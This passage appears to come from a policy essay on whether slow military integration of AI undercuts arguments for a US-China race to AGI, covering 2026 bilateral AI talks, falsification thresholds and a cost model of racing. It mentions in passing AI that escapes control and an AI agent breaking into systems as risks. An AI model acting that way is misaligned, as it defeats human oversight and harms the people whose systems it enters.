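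Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, which is another name for the stag hunt described earlier. It isn't enough for one state to hold back, because it could still suffer if its rival built a superintelligence and lost control of it. They propose an agreement not to build superintelligence, with ways to verify that both sides comply.

They expect verification to work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would not be part of the ordinary economy. Vaynman and Volpe apply much the same two tests to AI in general and reach the opposite conclusion. Both could be right if governments built superintelligence in a separate giant project. But companies now build their most capable models in commercial data centres, and it is hard to say at what point a larger commercial model would become a forbidden one.

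Katzke and Futerman's argument also complements the case from slow integration. They write that if AI improved military power gradually, rivals could probably keep up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. So racing is extremely dangerous if AI improves military power quickly, and there is much less to gain from it if the improvement is gradual. This leaves out an intermediate case, in which a lead could decide a war over Taiwan but rivals would not find it worth going to war to prevent. Some supporters of a lead worry about that case, and the trust dilemma has little bearing on their concern.

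### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described it as part of their economic and trade consultations. Later that month the two governments said they would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits again in November and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

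Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round of the US-China AI dialogue. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News group (聯合新聞網), gives 27 November as the date of the next round. Bessent said he expected that round to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgment in command, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

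The incident channel was still mostly an idea ten days before the scheduled meeting, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The China analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into systems in either country. Slow military adoption of AI does not delay that danger. Before the two governments could use the channel for such incidents, they would have to make their own companies report them.

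Military use came up separately, when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the two had agreed AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

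*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) observes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. A Czech article, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (volny.centrum.cz), asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Approving the whole operation would take one signature, but one officer approving each of the roughly 1,000 strikes on the first day of the war with Iran would have had about 86 seconds per target, even without sleeping.

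Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The American and Chinese armed forces hold their own talks and met twice in November. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the announced subjects were unsafe encounters at sea and in the air, crisis communication and the risk of miscalculation. The two sides are also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that progress has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves. Economic officials lead the separate talks about AI, and neither they nor the military officials have announced plans to discuss how armed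 forces integrate it.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up. In the same interview about Shenzhen, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead. Washington had further restricted China's access to advanced chips that week.

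In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries took two more years to reach the broader understanding in Shenzhen, which is not yet in writing. Claude's reported use in a war came less than two years after an announcement about its use on classified networks.

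## What would show the argument to be wrong

People who say that slow military adoption weakens the case for racing are making claims about the future, and so are people who favour racing. Both should be able to say now which events would prove them wrong. Most have not done this for military AI, but a few thresholds already exist.

The Pentagon wants new models to reach its forces within 30 days of public release. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) advises governments to rethink any assumption of slow progress if AI systems can complete software projects that take several weeks on their own, or if they automate more than half of AI research. Language models drafted most of the report, and researchers directed and checked it.

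Narayanan and Kapoor agree that their view of AI as a normal technology will have failed, or stopped being useful, if anyone develops and deploys "strong AGI" by November 2035. By strong AGI they mean AI that can do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. This test appears in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay they wrote with three AI 2027 authors, who also accept it, and published in Asterisk in November 2025. AI 2027 is a forecast in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people.

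### Tests of the reply

In the table, "proposed" marks a threshold that no source has set. These thresholds are debatable, but moderate changes to them would not alter the readings in the last column.

| Premise or step | What would count against it | Threshold | Reading in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces take years to turn new AI into power | New models reach the forces almost at once | 30 days, the Pentagon's rule | About seven months from announcement for new suppliers |
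| Same | A new model changes the outcome of operations, not only their tempo | Proposed: two operations within six months of its release | No known case |
| Same | A major military rebuilds its doctrine and units around AI | Proposed: a third of combat units within three years | Not in the United States; Ukraine changed quickly, but around drones that people fly |
| Leads in AI are short or erode | One state's lead lasts | Proposed: more than two years | Four to eight months |
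| Same | AI does most AI research, so leads in capability grow | Half, from Sarma and colleagues | Hard to judge from outside the laboratories |
| Both rivals integrate slowly | One integrates far faster | Proposed: in half its rival's time | Unknown, because China's record is so thin |
| The first state to have AGI gains little usable advantage | A use that needs little integration has a strategic effect alone | Proposed: a cyberattack by itself makes a government give up territory or end a war | No known case |
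| States therefore have less reason to race | Leaders accept that integration is slow but race just as hard | Proposed: no change of policy after two annual budgets | Some analysts already reason this way; leaders have given no dates |

Meeting the 30-day rule would show only that soldiers had access to AI. Faster targeting wouldn't be enough either. War on the Rocks reports that intelligence officials want Maven to help make 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour. Reaching that rate would show only that targeting was faster, unless it also let forces win something they would have lost at a slower pace. American forces have already used AI to strike Iran much faster, but Steckler finds that this brought no strategic success.

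Judging whether AI changed an outcome requires comparing forces that used it with similar forces that didn't. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic might allow such a comparison, because the Marine Corps within weeks ruled out using Claude in Maven, while federal agencies had up to six months to stop using it. If units that lost Claude did no worse than the others, Claude had little effect on their results. But the records are probably secret, and even officials might not know the answer because, according to War on the Rocks, no Pentagon office can evaluate generative AI independently on the scale needed.

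Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, told ChinaTalk that the Royal Air Force doesn't expect an autonomous fighter aircraft to be viable before 2040. Horowitz replied that armed forces are probably underestimating how fast AI will advance, but may be right about how long it takes to design and roll out a new aircraft. If squadrons of these aircraft were flying by the early 2030s, the claim that militaries integrate AI slowly would look much weaker, even for expensive hardware.

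There is already some evidence against the last step of the reply, because analysts such as Kahl and Mitre know that integration takes time but still want the United States to lead at the frontier. However, they don't run governments, and they also have economic reasons for wanting the lead.

Graylin's claim that benchmark leads "flip monthly" is also too strong. It may be true of companies, but American models have stayed slightly ahead of Chinese ones on Epoch AI's combined index since 2023.

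### Tests of the race argument

The race argument also includes the premise that a state's security depends on who gets a decisive advantage. Nobody can test that premise until someone has such an advantage, so it is not in the table.

| Premise | What would count against it | Threshold | Reading in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is feasible soon | Strong AGI does not arrive | By late 2035, from Asterisk | Too early to say; Aschenbrenner's date of 2027 comes due first |
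| AGI gives its first owner a decisive advantage | A state with a clear AI lead gains no measurable military advantage | Proposed: five years with a lead of at least six months | The American lead has averaged seven months since 2023, with no public evidence of a resulting military gain over China |
| Same | The newest AI gives no edge over slightly older AI | Proposed: equal forces win about equally often in exercises | No public results |
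| The rival is racing to AGI | China does not pool its computing power to build AGI | Proposed: by 2030 | No concerted effort so far |

The American lead since 2023 is awkward for supporters of racing, but they can fairly answer that today's AI is not AGI. Amadori and colleagues describe the expected advantage as the ability to neutralise any adversary cheaply and quickly "at some point", and that point may not have come. Still, if AI kept improving for years and the leader's armed forces did not become stronger relative to their rivals, the argument would depend entirely on a sudden jump.

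That jump is supposed to come from AI speeding up AI research, which people can measure now. A commenter on the blog Second Thoughts points out that, by the AI 2027 team's own estimates, events had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, but the speed-up of AI research had reached only 17 percent of the predicted level. Figures like these go out of date quickly, but they are useful because they could have shown the speed-up keeping pace with the prediction.

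A government could also test the military claim on a small scale. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that supporters of racing seem to imagine a level of AI that gives a decisive advantage over everyone with weaker AI, even if it is only one level weaker. Armed forces could hold exercises between two similar units, giving one the newest model and the other a model eight months older, which is roughly the American lead over China. If the difference between the models didn't matter, the unit with the newer one would win 15 or more of 20 exercises only about 2 percent of the time. Exercises differ from real war, and the newest model might still be well short of AGI. But the exercises would take months rather than years, and the results could count against either side of the debate.

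Rivals' behaviour is harder to interpret. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that states facing permanent subservience would turn to sabotage and even military strikes. If a government announced that it was close to AGI and its rivals did nothing visible, that would suggest they don't believe AGI gives a decisive advantage. But they might instead be sabotaging the project in secret, or be too afraid of retaliation to try.

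### Used but not decisive

Hardly anything could refute the prediction that militaries will adopt AI slowly if its defenders keep adjusting it. Suppose AI agents plan most American air operations by 2030. Someone who had predicted slow adoption could reply that the agents haven't won a war. If the agents then helped defeat a weak country, the same person could say that they wouldn't have defeated China.

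This has nearly happened in the debate about drones in Ukraine, where much of the disagreement is about what counts as a revolution rather than what drones do. CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) concluded that drones had transformed the battlefield but fell short of a revolution in military affairs, partly because both sides innovated so fast that neither gained a decisive edge. According to Columbia University's Saltzman Institute, the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 2023 that the equipment, though often new, had mostly not produced new results. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* judges a revolution by whether it brings victory, and doubts that technology alone can do so. By contrast, Zagorodnyuk's *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026) describes Ukraine as driving a change in doctrine.

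Victory is a poor measure of a technology's military value when both sides have it, because their gains can cancel out. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler, "We only stand thanks to drone pilots." Drones have won the war for neither side, but if he is right, Ukraine would probably have lost without them. The race argument is about a case where only one side has the technology, so a stalemate between two sides that both have it is weak evidence against the argument.

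Someone who says that armed forces use AI widely but not decisively has switched from claiming that the military advantage from AI will be delayed to claiming that it will be limited. The new claim may well be true, but the prediction of slow adoption would still have failed, and its defenders should say so. It would help if both sides agreed beforehand on a deadline and on who will judge the result.

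Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis about civilian AI, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), has a similar problem. They write that it strikes many readers as almost tautological, and that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone doubt it, because they expect slow effects even if AI improves rapidly. This is consistent, but it means very little news about models can count against the thesis. They also insist that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. The distinction is fair, but a determined sceptic can always ask for a stricter measure of real use.

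They do risk being wrong by predicting that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. According to a comment in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. People could argue for years about whether today's agents qualify, so a date is not much use without a precise description of what has to happen by then.

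Supporters of racing can also explain away any case where AI fails to bring a decisive advantage, by saying that it isn't AGI yet or that the lead was too short. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that people keep moving the goalposts, because once AI can do something they call it programming. Narayanan and Kapoor think that even afterwards we might not know that someone had built AGI. If so, nobody could say when a lead in AGI had begun, let alone show that it had brought no advantage.

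### What would change Horowitz's mind

Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, asked Horowitz which AI evaluation would convince him that AI was the next stealth bomber or the next nuclear weapon. Horowitz replied, "I just think that's the wrong way to think about it." He said AI is a general-purpose technology, not a specific device, so it affects national power partly through the economy.

Horowitz is right about evaluations. They test a model, and no one can tell from a score whether an army has the money, training and organisation to use it. He had already compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine in 2018, so he didn't invent his answer to escape the question.

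But people can still test claims about general-purpose technologies. Ding and Dafoe set out propositions about how and when such technologies affect armed forces, and the history of electricity provides plenty of evidence with known dates to test them against. Schneider said breakthroughs in materials science that go into weapons would convince him. Horowitz named several things AGI might deliver, including materials that make aircraft harder to detect by radar, batteries good enough for energy weapons and better sensors for finding submarines. He could have said which of these, and by what date, would make him think AGI was changing the military balance quickly.

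Later in the interview, while discussing fears of espionage against AI companies, he said that "non-falsifiable threat arguments" made him nervous, and that people with a legitimate argument should be able to state it in a form that evidence could refute. He did this for the idea that China might attack to stop the United States from reaching AGI, which he said would make sense only if AGI were a finishing line, coming second were worthless, and China could see what to hit and when. His own doubts about AGI's effect on military power need a similar list of conditions.

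### Deciding before the evidence arrives

The evidence may come too late to guide policy. According to Asterisk, people from both camps spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Both expected the world of early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025. If they are right, the events that would distinguish between their views may not happen until the 2030s. It would then take years to observe how armed forces integrate AGI. If AGI arrived in 2030 and a government waited three years to see the results, it would be deciding in 2033.

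The clearest proof that AGI gives a decisive advantage would be a state using that advantage, and by then its rivals could do little about it. Sarma and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare for AGI even if they think it unlikely, as they should for a war over Taiwan. A government that has to choose before it knows whether AGI gives a decisive advantage could wrongly assume that it does or wrongly assume that it doesn't.

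| Mistake | Main costs | Can the state recover? |
|---|---|---|
| It races, although a lead would have brought little military power | Money, weaker safety checks, an alarmed rival and a lost chance of agreement | Mostly, unless the race leads to war or to AI that escapes control |
| It holds back, although a lead would have brought power quickly | Coercion or defeat, if its rival did not hold back too | Perhaps never, if the rival's advantage is decisive |

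The second mistake looks worse, but Rendall and colleagues point out that a state can race and still lose. Suppose racing does 10 units of harm whether or not it works, and defeat by a rival with a usable lead does 100. If racing always prevented that defeat, a state should race once it thought the chance of defeat without racing was above 10 percent. If racing worked only half the time, the threshold would be 20 percent. If it also did 50 units of harm instead of 10, because of the risk of war or of losing control of AI, the state would gain nothing by racing even if it were certain to be defeated otherwise. These numbers are invented, but two people who agree about integration could still disagree about racing because they differ on how often it works or how much harm it does.

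Some policies make sense whichever view is right. Despite its writers' differences, the joint essay in Asterisk supports independent audits of AI companies, protection for whistleblowers and governments with enough expertise to notice if AI began improving rapidly in secret. A government can also secure its networks and protect its companies' models from theft, which would make it less vulnerable if it held back and its rival didn't.

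The government could also decide now how it would respond to particular results. If the newer model kept winning exercises by a wide margin, the government would have reason to seek talks urgently, since a rival running the same exercises would probably get the same result. If the newer model made no difference year after year, the government could spend less on staying ahead. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual reviews will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s.
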